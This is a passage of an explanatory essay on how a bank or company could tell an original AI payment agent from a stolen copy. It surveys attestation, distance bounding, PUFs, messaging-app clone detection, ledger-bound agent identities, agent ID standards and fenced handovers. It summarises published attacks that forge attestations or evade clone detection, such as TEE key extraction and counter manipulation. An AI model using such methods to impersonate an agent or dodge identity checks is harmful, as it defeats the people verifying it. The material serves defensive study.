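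The usual defence is to tie the attestation to the connection. A creates a key for its connection to the bank, and the chip signs that key along with r and m. B can forward the reply, but it doesn't have the private half of A's connection key. However, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestations to connections, and none of them prevented relaying. A client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. SC Media attributes the flaw to a protocol that verifies what software a server runs but not where the server is.

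A verifier can limit where a machine is by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives after time t, and the machine needs at least time p to compute it, the distance d is at most:

d = c(t − p) / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. If the reply takes 12 microseconds and the computation takes 2, the machine is at most 1,500 metres away. A cheater may have faster hardware than the verifier expects, so a cautious verifier sets the computation time p to zero and allows for a distance of up to 1,800 metres.

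Signing takes too long for this to work with an ordinary attestation. A TPM can take many milliseconds to sign, and a single unexplained millisecond could mean the chip is another 150 kilometres away. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1993) solves this by moving the slow work out of the timed part. The chip first commits to, say, 20 secret random bits. The bank then sends 20 bits of its own, one at a time, and the chip immediately answers each with a 1 if it differs from the matching secret bit and a 0 if it doesn't. Afterwards the chip reveals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange. If the chip is too far away, its answers can't reach B in time, so B must guess and will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

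If the two servers are 100 metres apart, relaying adds about 0.7 microseconds of travel time. The bank could not detect this over an internet connection whose delays vary by milliseconds. It would need a trusted device close to the first server, and chips built for exchanges timed this precisely, which standard TPMs are not. The bank would then know that the enrolled chip is near the device, but B could still be the system using the chip.

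### Chips without a stored key

No two chips are exactly alike, because their wires and transistors vary in ways the maker cannot control. A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses this variation to identify a chip without a stored key. The verifier sends a challenge, and the chip returns a response that depends on its imperfections. In one common type, the chip reads its memory cells just after power-on, before any program has written to them. Each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 because of a tiny imbalance in its transistors.

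The readings are noisy, so the bank accepts a new response, R′, if it differs from the enrolled one in no more than a set number of bits, k:

number of differing bits(R, R′) ≤ k

Suppose a response has 128 bits, the right chip gets each bit wrong 5% of the time, and any other chip matches each bit half the time. On average, the right chip will differ from the enrolled response in about 6 bits, and a wrong chip will differ in 64. If the bank allows up to k = 25 differing bits and the bits vary independently, it will refuse the right chip about once in a billion readings, and the probability that it accepts a particular wrong chip is about one in a trillion.

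B's server would fail this check, but software can imitate some PUFs despite the word "unclonable" in their name. In a second type of PUF, the challenge sets the route for two electrical signals that race through the chip, and the response depends on which arrives first. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair and colleagues trained a program on challenges and responses from simulated chips of this type. After about 2,600 examples from a 64-stage design, the program predicted about 99% of new responses. They later got similar results with real chips. An attacker needs to collect enough challenges and responses, but does not need to open the chip. The resulting program is ordinary software, so a thief could install it alongside B to answer new challenges.

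In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier and colleagues describe making a physical copy of the memory-based type. They altered a second chip until it gave the same response as the first. This required having both chips and the equipment of a semiconductor laboratory, so a government or a large company could do it, but most thieves could not.

A newer proposal, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), uses physical variation to identify rented GPUs. It uses small timing differences to recognise an individual GPU and tie it to a network location. A customer can run the test on a consumer GPU without special hardware or a key from NVIDIA.

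### How researchers have forged attestations

Attestation keys are also less secure than the principle "created in the chip and never exported" suggests. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe how they recorded the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory and used it to work out the key on which Intel's attestations depend. Intel's status check rated the machine fully up to date. They needed physical access to the server, control of its operating system, and equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000.

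With the key, the researchers could sign a report that software was running in a TEE when it was running on an ordinary computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They attribute the weakness to a change Intel made to protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel's newer method always encrypts the same data at a given place in memory to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values.

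A thief could use this attack to run B unprotected on the second server while assuring the bank that B was running in a TEE. If the bank accepts any genuine machine, the thief can use a key from any suitable Intel machine, without physical access to the first server. The thief has to extract the first server's own key only if the bank accepts no other processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar restriction, in which users accept only processors known to be in physically secure places, and report that some services are adopting it.

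In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). When the attack became public in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. A few weeks earlier, KU Leuven had announced Battering RAM, which used a module costing less than 50 euros to attack servers with an older kind of memory.

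The makers' position is reasonable for a large cloud provider with guards and locked doors. It is less reassuring when the bank has reason to distrust the server's owner. Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine.

In 2026, researchers disclosed at least three more ways to produce false attestations. Fabricked interferes with how an AMD processor routes data to memory during start-up (Tom's Hardware). DDRop silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor reads back old data as if it were current (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). Mior also attacks AMD's start-up process (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

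| Attack | Attestations affected | Access required | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (April) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Firmware updates |
| DDRop (September) | Intel TDX | Control of the server's software, and brief physical access to insert a circuit board costing under $200 | Outside the threat model |
| Mior (November) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines and of the start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Firmware updates, with one for server makers planned for December |

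SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that a simple software patch can't remove the weakness behind DDRop. AMD does treat the other two as flaws to fix. The researchers behind Mior note that AMD tells customers not to trust the start-up firmware, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who has changed it. They tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

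The Mior team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. The genuine processor signs these reports, so enrolling that processor would not protect the bank from an attacker who controls the first server. The bank can require up-to-date firmware instead. AMD's notice about the flaw behind Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, lists the minimum security version that contains the fix for each type of processor. A verifier can refuse a report that gives an older version, but this helps only against flaws that the maker has fixed.

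### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Someone with good enough tools could in principle duplicate any of these chips, but no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Wootters and Zurek proved this in 1982 in *A Single Quantum Cannot Be Cloned*, and Dieks proved it independently the same year.

The proof is short. Any two quantum states have an overlap, s, which is 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart and 1 if they are identical. Quantum processes leave overlaps unchanged, and the overlap of two pairs of particles is the product of the separate overlaps. A machine that turned each particle into two copies of itself would therefore change the overlap from s to s². Since the overlap can't change:

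s = s²

This is true only if s is 0 or 1. A photon polarised vertically and one polarised diagonally have an overlap of about 0.71, and 0.71² is about 0.5, so no machine can copy both. The physical states that represent 0 and 1 in an ordinary computer have an overlap of 0. Any two different weight files also have an overlap of 0, so the theorem does not forbid copying them.

Stephen Wiesner had already found a use for uncopyable states around 1970, though his paper, *Conjugate Coding*, did not appear until 1983. He imagined a banknote that carries a serial number and a row of particles. The bank prepares each particle in one of four states, chosen at random, and records its choices. To check the note later, it uses those records to choose the right measurement for each particle. A forger doesn't know which measurements to use, and the wrong one disturbs the particle. Molina, Vidick and Watrous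 (2012) proved that a forger's best chance of turning one n-particle note into two that both pass is (3/4)ⁿ, or about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 particles.

Scott Aaronson asked in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009) whether a quantum state could protect a program from being copied. The state would let the user run the program on any input without letting them make a second working copy. This can't work for a program whose behaviour someone can learn from its answers, because that person could write a new one. For all other programs, Aaronson proved that copy-protection is possible in an idealised setting where everyone can consult a special black box. Ananth and La Placa showed in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021) that, under cryptographic assumptions, some of these programs cannot be copy-protected without the black box.

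To protect a language model this way, a developer would have to turn the whole network into a quantum program, delete every ordinary copy of the weights, and run the result on a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. Even then, a rival might train an imitation on the model's answers.

A less ambitious option is for the developer to leave the weights as they are and give the agent one of Wiesner's banknotes as its credential. Copying the agent at noon would then produce two agents but only one banknote. A thief with access to the first server could still move the banknote to the second server, and the bank would pay B.

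## Telling copies apart by what happens after the copying

A verifier may not need any special hardware if it can use what A and B do after noon. They stop being exact copies once one of them receives something that the other does not, such as an invoice that a supplier emails to A at 12:01. A system's next state depends on its present state and its latest input:

next state = f(state, input)

Two copies of a deterministic AI stay identical as long as they receive the same inputs in the same order, and diverge at the first input that differs. Language models usually diverge sooner, because each copy samples its own replies at random and keeps them in memory.

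A bank can't use this difference if it doesn't know what A received. If it asks both systems what has arrived since noon, A will describe its invoice, B may describe another invoice or make one up, and the bank will have nothing to compare the answers with. It needs to have dealt with one of the systems after the copying, or to have a record of what happened to that system, just as Susan Calvin knew which lessons her missing robot had received.

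The bank could create such a record by sending a random 128-bit number over one of its two connections at 12:01 and keeping a copy of the number. A system that returns it at 12:05 is almost certainly the one that received it, unless somebody copied that system again after 12:01 or passed the number on. However, the system that received the number may have been B.

Several existing methods do something similar automatically, by making each exchange depend on the one before.

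### A counter that should only go up

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, is a standard for logging in to websites with a private key instead of a password (the first draft of its fourth version is W3C's *Web Authentication*, 2026). An authenticator, such as a phone or a plug-in security key, holds the private key. Each signed login includes a number called the signature counter. ImperialViolet's blog post *Signature counters* (2023) explains that the counter is optional and stays at zero on devices that don't use it. Once a website has seen a nonzero value, the device must send a higher number every time.

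The website stores the last number it accepted. According to *JWEBAUTHN 13*, a note from the login-software project Shibboleth, a higher number replaces the stored one, while an equal or lower number is a sign that two copies of the key may be in use.

Suppose A signs its payment requests in this way and stores the key and the counter in its files. At noon, the bank's stored value and the counter in each copy are all 41. The table assumes that the bank records a warning when a number is too low but takes no other action.

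| Event after noon | Number sent | Value stored by the bank beforehand | Bank's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| B signs its first request | 42 | 41 | Accepts it and stores 42 |
| A signs its first request | 42 | 42 | Flags it |
| A signs its second request | 43 | 42 | Accepts it and stores 43 |
| B signs its second request | 43 | 43 | Flags it |

After the second event, the bank has good reason to suspect that a duplicate exists, but the request it flagged came from the original. According to the standard, as quoted in the W3C discussion *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter*, a mismatch does not indicate whether the clone or the original carried out the current operation.

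If both systems add one each time, the bank flags a request unless its sender has signed more requests since noon than the other system has. The bank will therefore correctly flag a copy that signs less often than the original, but it will flag the original if the copy signs more often. A thief who can edit B's files can get A flagged without keeping B busy, by setting B's counter so that its first request carries the number 1,000. A's next 959 requests will then all be too low.

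A clone could also try resetting its counter to zero, which normally means that a device has no counter. Lundberg (2022), in a W3C discussion, argues that websites must treat a return to zero like any other decrease, or the clone could go undetected. Under the standard, each website decides whether to reject a login with a low number and whether to store that number. Firstyear (2021) worries that some websites will store a number that has gone backwards, including a zero set by tampering.

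False alarms are also possible. If A sends requests 42 and 43 almost at once, 43 may arrive first and make 42 look as if it came from a clone. A participant in the W3C discussion about these race conditions doubted that a website could tell them from cloned or faulty devices. Restoring A from last week's backup would also cause a false alarm, because the backup contains last week's counter.

ImperialViolet advises websites to ignore the counter. Support for it may be weakening. In early 2026, Miller was looking for a way to let the simulated authenticators that developers use for testing stop raising the counter, after another contributor argued that the simulated ones should behave like real devices.

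### Keys that change with every exchange

B can predict the next counter value because it has the current one, but it can't predict a key that depends on random numbers chosen after noon. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, in *On Post-compromise Security* (2016), gave the first formal definitions of post-compromise security, which is protection when communicating with somebody whose secrets an attacker already has. They also proved that two protocols for agreeing on keys achieve it. Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, in *How fast do you heal?*, describe it as limiting the damage from a break-in to a certain number of messages, after which the channel "heals".

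The messaging app Signal does this with the double ratchet. The two parties share a secret root key. Whenever one of them switches from receiving to sending, it chooses a new private number, uses it in a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and mixes the result into the root key. The exchange lets both parties compute the same secret while sending only public numbers.

Suppose A and the bank use this method with numbers small enough to check by hand. At noon, A's private number is 6, and the bank already has the matching public number, 5⁶ mod 23 = 8, where "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

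1. The bank chooses a new private number, 15, and sends A the public number 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
2. The bank computes 8¹⁵ mod 23 and A computes 19⁶ mod 23. Both get 2, which they mix into the root key. B also has the 6 and the old root key, so if it intercepts the 19, it can do the same.
3. A replies. It chooses a new private number, 13, and sends the bank 5¹³ mod 23 = 21.
4. A computes 19¹³ mod 23 and the bank computes 21¹⁵ mod 23. Both get 7, and they mix that in too.

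B may have seen the 19 and the 21, but it doesn't have the 15 or the 13, so it can't work out the 7. It could try every possibility with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. From A's reply onwards, B can't read the conversation or send a message that fits into it.

The new private number must come from randomness that was not in the copied state. If A's random numbers come from a generator that was copied at noon and has received no fresh randomness since, B can generate the 13 as well. Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues (2020), in *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging*, point out that if each new key depends only on the old state and on messages that anyone could see, someone who has copied the old state can compute every later key. The double ratchet avoids this by using public-key cryptography.

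The method also depends on A completing the exchange. If B sends the reply in step 3 with its own random number, the bank will share the new root key with B and lock A out, because the mathematics works the same way for the original and the copy. The error when A next sends a message may alert the bank, but a thief who controls A's network connection can block that message. The bank will then see one uninterrupted conversation with B.

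### Cloning experiments on messaging apps

Cremers and colleagues tested how ten messaging apps behaved when somebody cloned one user's device. They used simulated Android phones for most apps and virtual desktop computers for two. In each test, two users exchanged ten messages, then the researchers copied one user's entire device. The original exchanged another ten messages with the partner while the clone was offline. Finally, the original went offline and the clone took its place.

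Five of the apps (Signal, WhatsApp, Viber, Olvid and Threema) kept all ten of the middle messages from the clone. Telegram X revealed all ten, which the researchers expected because its method wasn't designed to recover from a compromise. When the clone tried to continue the conversation, six apps, including WhatsApp, let it send and receive messages without any error or warning. In Signal and Wire, the receiving app could not decrypt the messages and displayed an error. Olvid blocked the clone's outgoing messages but still delivered messages to it. Only Skype's private conversations ended completely, with a notice on both devices. Later versions of the apps may behave differently.

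Four of the apps used the same Signal software library, so the library alone does not explain the differences. The researchers suspect that some developers chose to tolerate lost data. When people lose their phones and reinstall an app, it has none of the old keys. A lenient app then starts a new session instead of blocking the conversation, as a strict one would. Developers of one popular app told the researchers that they had chosen the lenient approach.

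If an app lets users recover after losing all their data, a clone can pretend to be the original after such a loss and start a new session with the partner. When the original next sends a message, its keys no longer match, so the app may start another session, and the clone can do the same again. Cremers and colleagues conclude that an app which tolerates this kind of loss can't provide full post-compromise security. In *Formal Analysis of Session-Handling in Secure Messaging* (2023), Cremers, Jacomme and Naska reported practical cases in which a clone could defeat this protection in Signal, and traced the problem to the software that manages sessions.

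The bank faces the same choice if the company restores its agent from last week's backup. The restored agent has last week's keys, so a strict bank will refuse it. If the bank lets any agent with a valid long-term credential start again, B can start again too.

### Detecting clones without false alarms

Cremers and colleagues also propose a way to tolerate lost data and still detect many clones. When two parties start a session, each computes an "epoch key", which is a hash of their first root key. Every message then includes an extra 36 bytes, made up of a counter and a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the epoch key can compute.

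The receiver concludes that its partner has been cloned if the code is wrong or the counter is lower than the last one it accepted. It accepts an equal counter, because a device may send a message and then fail to save the new value. The bank would therefore raise no alarm if A sent 42 after B had sent 42, whereas a website using WebAuthn would. If B had also sent 43, the bank would detect the duplicate, because A's 42 would be too low.

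The epoch key deals with a clone that claims to have lost its data. Suppose B starts a new session and sends three messages, so the bank's stored counter is 3. A doesn't know about this and sends its next message with the number 42. The message would pass a check of the counter alone, because 42 is higher than 3, but A computed the authentication code with the old epoch key, so the check of the code fails.

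The researchers used the automated prover Tamarin to prove that this method gives no false alarms, meaning that whenever an honest user's app reports that the partner has been cloned, somebody has cloned the partner. The proof covers any number of users and any sequence of lost data, but it assumes that messages from each device arrive in order and that none go missing. It also assumes that the attacker uses the cloned app only through its normal interface and does not alter messages on the network.

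That last assumption is reasonable for somebody with a stolen copy of a phone, but less so for a thief who has copied an AI agent and can rewrite its code. The thief could make B send 42 with every message, so the bank's stored value would stay at 42 and the number in A's next message would not be too low. A thief who can interfere with the network might also cause a false alarm, for instance by resending an old message.

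No method of this kind is guaranteed to detect every clone. If B contacts the bank first and A then sends nothing, or the thief blocks A, the bank receives no conflicting message. An alarm shows only that a duplicate exists. Cremers and colleagues state that the receiver cannot tell whether the latest message came from the clone or the original.

### A network derived from its own key

The bank sees only its own conversation, so A and B could each contact a different bank without causing a conflict. A shared public history can prevent this among everyone who consults it. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) records an agent's history on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. He also derives the agent's neural network from the private key that signs its entries, so nobody can keep the key and substitute another network.

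The network is very small. It takes 5 input numbers and has 16 internal numbers, called its hidden state, and 5 outputs. It therefore needs 16 × 5 + 16 × 16 + 5 × 16 = 416 weights. Registration works as follows:

1. The owner generates a random 32-byte private key, sk.
2. A standard function called HKDF expands sk and a fixed public label into 1,664 bytes, or four for each weight: W = HKDF(sk, label).
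3. The owner sends the ledger the public key, a hash of W, and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same private key.

The ledger then accepts the agent's history one step at a time. At step t, the network combines its previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, with a new input, xₜ:

hₜ = hardtanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁)

yₜ = W₃hₜ

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the three groups of weights, yₜ is the output, and hardtanh replaces anything below −1 or above 1 with that limit. The agent sends the ledger a hash of the new hidden state, along with a proof that it computed the step correctly. The program on the ledger accepts the step only if all of these conditions hold:

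- The proof is valid.
- The weights have the hash that the owner registered.
- The agent's key has signed the step number and the new hash.
- The step starts from the hidden state whose hash the ledger currently stores.

The ledger then replaces the stored hash with the new one. A competing step that starts from the old hash will fail, so the ledger never contains two steps that follow the same one. Recent entries can still be replaced in rare cases, so a careful verifier waits until the network has finalised them.

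Suzuki ran the agent on a public test network of the Solana blockchain, where the coins have no monetary value. It completed 166 steps in 2.36 days, about one every 20 minutes, and the ledger rejected none of them. The program that submitted the steps restarted twice and resumed from the ledger's record each time. In a separate test, generating the proof for one step averaged about 39 seconds on a graphics processor.

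### Different keys, same key

To check that different keys produce networks that behave differently, Suzuki gave two agents, alice and bob, separate keys and the same sequence of inputs. After each step, he measured the Euclidean distance between their hidden states, each a list of 16 numbers. The distance averaged 0.68 over 20 steps. He had decided in advance that two agents with an average below 0.1 would count as too similar to distinguish.

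He also simulated 500 other pairs of agents with different keys. Their average distances ranged from 0.44 to 1.75, with a median of 0.93. All of these distances were above the threshold, and alice and bob were more alike than most of the pairs.

As a control, Suzuki compared two agents with the same key. The distance between them was exactly zero at every step, because they had identical weights and inputs and the network uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences between machines. This is the result that applies to A and B, since copying an agent copies its key. The experiment is good evidence that different keys lead to different behaviour, but anyone with the key can rebuild the same network.

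### Two copies submitting the next step

Suzuki tested the rule against competing steps by submitting two transactions at the same time, both starting from the agent's third step. The first to land moved the agent to its fourth step, and the program rejected the other. The transactions contained the same step and differed only in their computation limits, 400,000 and 400,001 units, which Suzuki varied because Solana discards exact duplicates. The test shows that the program can put simultaneous requests in order, but it did not involve two copies whose histories had separated.

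Suppose A and B both have the hidden state from step 3 and then receive different inputs. The rules imply that if B submitted its fourth step first, A's fourth step would fail because the stored hash had changed. A couldn't submit a fifth step either, because its hidden state wouldn't match B's.

If A and B have received the same inputs, they have the same hidden state after step 4, whichever of them submitted it, so either can submit step 5. A later version of Suzuki's design publishes the inputs on the ledger, so a copy could use them to update its own hidden state and take over from the other at any point. The ledger would still contain one orderly history, but both copies would have contributed to it.

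The key can also register a second record under another program or on another blockchain. Suzuki notes that these histories would be independent, although anyone could see that they belong to the same key. A and B could therefore each have a valid history in a different place, so a bank has to decide in advance which record to consult.

### When a thief has the key

Suzuki accepts theft of the private key as a risk his design does not address. A thief with the key has full authority over the agent, and the ledger has no way to transfer that authority to a new key. The owner can only abandon the identity and register a new one, and nothing on the ledger would connect the two. Deriving a replacement from the old key would not help, because the thief could derive it too. Suzuki suggests that a future version could require approval from a recovery key that the owner chose at registration and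 stored separately.

Suzuki also tested other attacks, and the program rejected a step with different weights, an old step sent again, and several kinds of invalid signature. But he wrote the attacks himself and held the agents' keys while running them. The tests are useful checks that the program enforces its rules in those cases. Protection against an outsider without the key depends on the cryptographic assumptions and on the software being correct.

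The company couldn't use this design as it stands for its payment agent. The 416 weights are random and untrained, and training them would break their connection to the key, but a language model's weights are useful only because of training. Suzuki proposes that a language-based agent could instead record signed hashes of its prompts and memories, and keep its identity even if it switched to another model. That would preserve the single history, but B would still begin with A's key and memories.

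### Detecting, excluding and identifying

A bank can catch a duplicate without knowing which system is the original. The table separates three results for the methods above, assuming both copies have everything A held at noon.

| Method | Can it detect a duplicate? | Does it let only one system continue? | Can it identify the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature counter | Yes, if both systems sign, but with false alarms | No, because either can move ahead | No |
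| Changing keys, strictly enforced | An error may reveal one, but so may lost data | Yes, the one that completes the exchange | No |
| Message counter with an epoch key | Often, if both systems send messages | No, it only raises an alarm | No |
| Public ledger with one next step | A rejected step may reveal one | It allows one history, which both may continue if their states match | No |

Detecting a duplicate is most useful to the company, which can then stop both systems and investigate, even if the bank can't say which one to stop. The bank may care more about keeping a single history. If each payment is a numbered step, the bank won't pay twice for the same step, but its one payment may go to the thief.

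Treating whichever system acts first as the original can be worse than guessing. Suppose the original, A, sends payment requests at random times, ten minutes apart on average, and a thief has the copy, B, send a single request one minute after the copying. The chance that A sends a request before B does is 1 − e^(−1/10), or about 10%. A bank that trusts the first system to contact it would choose B about nine times out of ten.

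Later events can identify the original only if somebody connects one of them to the system that was running before noon. An engineer at the first server could do this at 12:01 by entering a random number directly into A and giving the same number to the bank. If A returns the number at 12:05, the bank can recognise it as the system on that server, provided nobody has copied A again or moved it since. The bank is relying on the engineer to have known which server was running the system before noon.

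## Registries, credentials and the power to name one copy as authorised

The bank doesn't need anyone to know what happened that morning if the company tells it which system may make payments from now on. The company, or a registry working for it, keeps a record outside both systems that names one of them as its payment agent. The bank checks every request against this record and refuses the other system, however alike the two are. This settles identity by appointment, so the company doesn't have to find out which system came first.

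The record has to contain the agent's name, what it may do, and a way for the bank to recognise the appointed system. Recognition is the hard part. If the bank recognises the agent by a private key stored in A's state, then B has that key too, and the company has in effect appointed both. The main question for each scheme below is therefore what its identifier refers to.

### What each scheme names

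In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for naming individual running systems. They compare an AI's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up its maintenance history. Their ID consists of an identifier, a string unique to one instance, and attributes such as the operator's name, test results or earlier incidents.

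Chan and colleagues treat an instance as one user and one context window (the text a model has in view), which is roughly one chat session. A new instance begins if the user regenerates a reply. By the same reasoning, B should count as a new instance and have its own ID. They also suggest linking an instance's ID to the IDs of any instances it creates, which would let an investigator trace B back to A.

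A thief who runs B, a stolen copy of A, will have it use A's ID rather than apply for a new one. Chan and colleagues call this instance spoofing. They distinguish it from altering an ID in transit, which encrypted connections prevent, and from forging one, which digital signatures prevent. To counter instance spoofing, they suggest binding the ID to each output, as the existing C2PA standard binds statements of origin to images. How well this works depends on who holds the signing key. If a cloud company runs the model and signs its outputs, B can't get its outputs signed when it runs on the thief's own server. If the key is stored in A's files, B has the key too and can sign its outputs as A.

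SPIFFE, the industry standard for identifying running software, gives a program a name of the form spiffe://trust-domain/path. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, a helper program on each server checks properties of any process that asks for a credential, such as its user account, its packaged software and the cloud machine it runs on. If these match what the company has registered for a name, the process receives a short-lived certificate in that name.

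Otsuka and colleagues write that this distinguishes thousands of simultaneous instances of one agent. Whether those instances get different names depends on which properties the company registered. If it registered only an account and a software package, every replica that matches both gets the same name. That is convenient for a company with fifty interchangeable servers, but a backup B started under the same account would share A's name. If the company also registered the particular machine, A and B would have different names. A thief's server would have no helper program that the company trusts, so B could not obtain a new certificate there. B could still use the certificate copied from A until it expired.

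Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents uses agent cards. A card is a small file at a standard web address that lists an agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The publisher can sign the card, but the signature remains valid on any copy of the card. If a bank starts the conversation, a signed card helps it reach A's server at the listed address, provided nobody has redirected that address. The card doesn't help the bank judge an incoming request from B. Otsuka and colleagues add that no third party confirms what the publisher writes on the card.

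Other proposals attach names to cryptographic keys. *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026), an exploratory draft, gives an agent a name that resembles an email address and ties it to a pair of signing keys. The agent's owner publishes the public key, and any system with a copy of the private key can use the name.

Drake's registry allows one agent identity to have several devices, and it grades those devices. The May 2026 version has five grades, called trust tiers. The last column below shows how they apply to the copying at noon.

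| Tier | What holds the key | Drake's rating against mass-produced identities | Does copying A's files give B the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM, either a separate chip or part of the processor | Highest | No |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | High | No |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave | Medium | No, if the protection works |
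| Virtual | A TPM simulated in software | Medium, but not against the operator of the host | Only if the copier also has the host's data |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Lowest | Yes |

Each login token includes the tier of the device the agent last used, so a bank could accept only tokens from the top two tiers. Drake warns that a high tier does not make an agent trustworthy. A new identity with a good chip has no record of behaviour, while an identity that has used a software key for years may have an excellent record.

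### The state of the standards

No finished standard covers registration, appointment and revocation together. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten technical and regulatory documents and judged only one entry, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, ready for production. SPIFFE and WIMSE cover identity but leave authorisation to other systems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It listed topics for further work, including authentication, authorisation and keeping evidence of who did what, but gave no guidance on how to implement them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards the same month.

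The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft. Drafts carry no endorsement and expire within six months. The draft that Otsuka and colleagues discuss most, AIMS, combines SPIFFE certificates with freshly signed requests and records of each agent's owner. In April its security section read "TODO Security", and the draft was still an individual submission.

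Drake's draft is also an individual submission, and it had not entered any of the IETF's publication streams when Drake revised it on 26 October 2026. The new title describes the identities as "durable", replacing "hardware-anchored" in the May title. In the May version, the planned global registry had no governing body or operator. Drake instructed verifiers to treat any identity in it as unverifiable until it opened. In the meantime, organisations could run their own registries under their internet domain names.

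### How companies identify their agents now

The figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite for separate agent identities (21.9%) and shared keys (45.6%) come from a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells API management software. They present the figures as parts of one breakdown, in which the remaining organisations let agents use human credentials. Shadow AI Watch, a website that reports on unapproved uses of AI, describes the 45.6% more narrowly, as the share using shared keys when one agent logs in to another. If that is right, the two figures measure different things, and one organisation could be counted in both.

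Another survey produced very different results. The security company Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of the organisations required a unique identity for each agent and enforced the rule, 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently, and only 3% acknowledged that agents shared or inherited credentials.

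The gap between 3% and 45.6% is too large to be sampling error. The surveys worded their questions differently, and respondents may have described their company's policy more favourably than its practice. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% limited agents to the access they needed. Both sponsors sell products that address the problem. So neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many companies could tell a bank which running agent they had authorised.

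Fewer companies seem to keep the record that appointment requires. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the identity company Strata, found that 21% maintained a real-time registry of their agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes another survey, in which 15% of respondents were unsure who was responsible for agents' access. A bank that calls such a company at 12:05 may find no one who can answer.

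An incident at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, shows why the responsible person matters. According to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, a Vercel employee adopted an AI tool and gave it broad access. Malicious software later compromised the tool's maker, and attackers used an access token to get into Vercel's internal systems and customers' environments. By the article's account, the token was genuine, so a service that checked only whether it was valid would have accepted it. The article promotes a security company's survey, which makes it a weak source for technical details.

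### Handing authority to a new server

Even a company with a good registry has to change the record when it moves its agent. Zhao and Zhao's procedure is meant to ensure that the old and new servers never both act as the agent. It relies on an epoch, a number that goes up whenever the right to act changes hands. Software that follows the procedure refuses work under an old epoch, which engineers call fencing. If the company moved its payment agent this way, the steps would be:

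1. **Fence the old server.** It stops taking new invoices, finishes or cancels the work in progress, and raises the epoch.
2. **Save a checkpoint.** The checkpoint contains the versions of the agent's identity record, code and memory, along with its unfinished tasks.
3. **Validate the checkpoint.** The new server checks hashes, history and file formats, and whether it has the capabilities that the tasks need, before changing anything of its own.
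4. **Bind the agent to its surroundings.** The new server connects the agent to the local model, tools and credentials.
5. **Rehydrate.** The new server loads the saved state and starts fresh sessions, but accepts no work until the whole state is in place.
6. **Verify and resume.** After checking that the agent works, the new server takes a higher epoch, settles any action whose outcome is unclear, and continues the same tasks.

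For a payment agent, an unclear outcome would be a payment that the old server sent without recording the bank's reply. Zhao and Zhao's software gives each outside action a unique key before performing it. If the bank stores these keys, the new server can resend the payment without the bank paying twice. If a service neither stores the keys nor lets the agent check what happened, the software stops rather than risk a duplicate.

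This would also help at noon. Any payment A had already labelled would have the same label in B, so the bank would make it only once. An invoice that arrived after noon could get a different label from each system, unless the software built the label from the invoice number.

Zhao and Zhao moved their agent from a laptop to a desktop computer and back, switched it from Codex to Claude, and then changed its chat service. Its identity record stayed the same throughout, while its epoch rose from 8 to 14. In a second test, an agent sorted four records on the laptop, then finished the task on the desktop by adding them up correctly. After the handover, the agent could not be restarted on the laptop.

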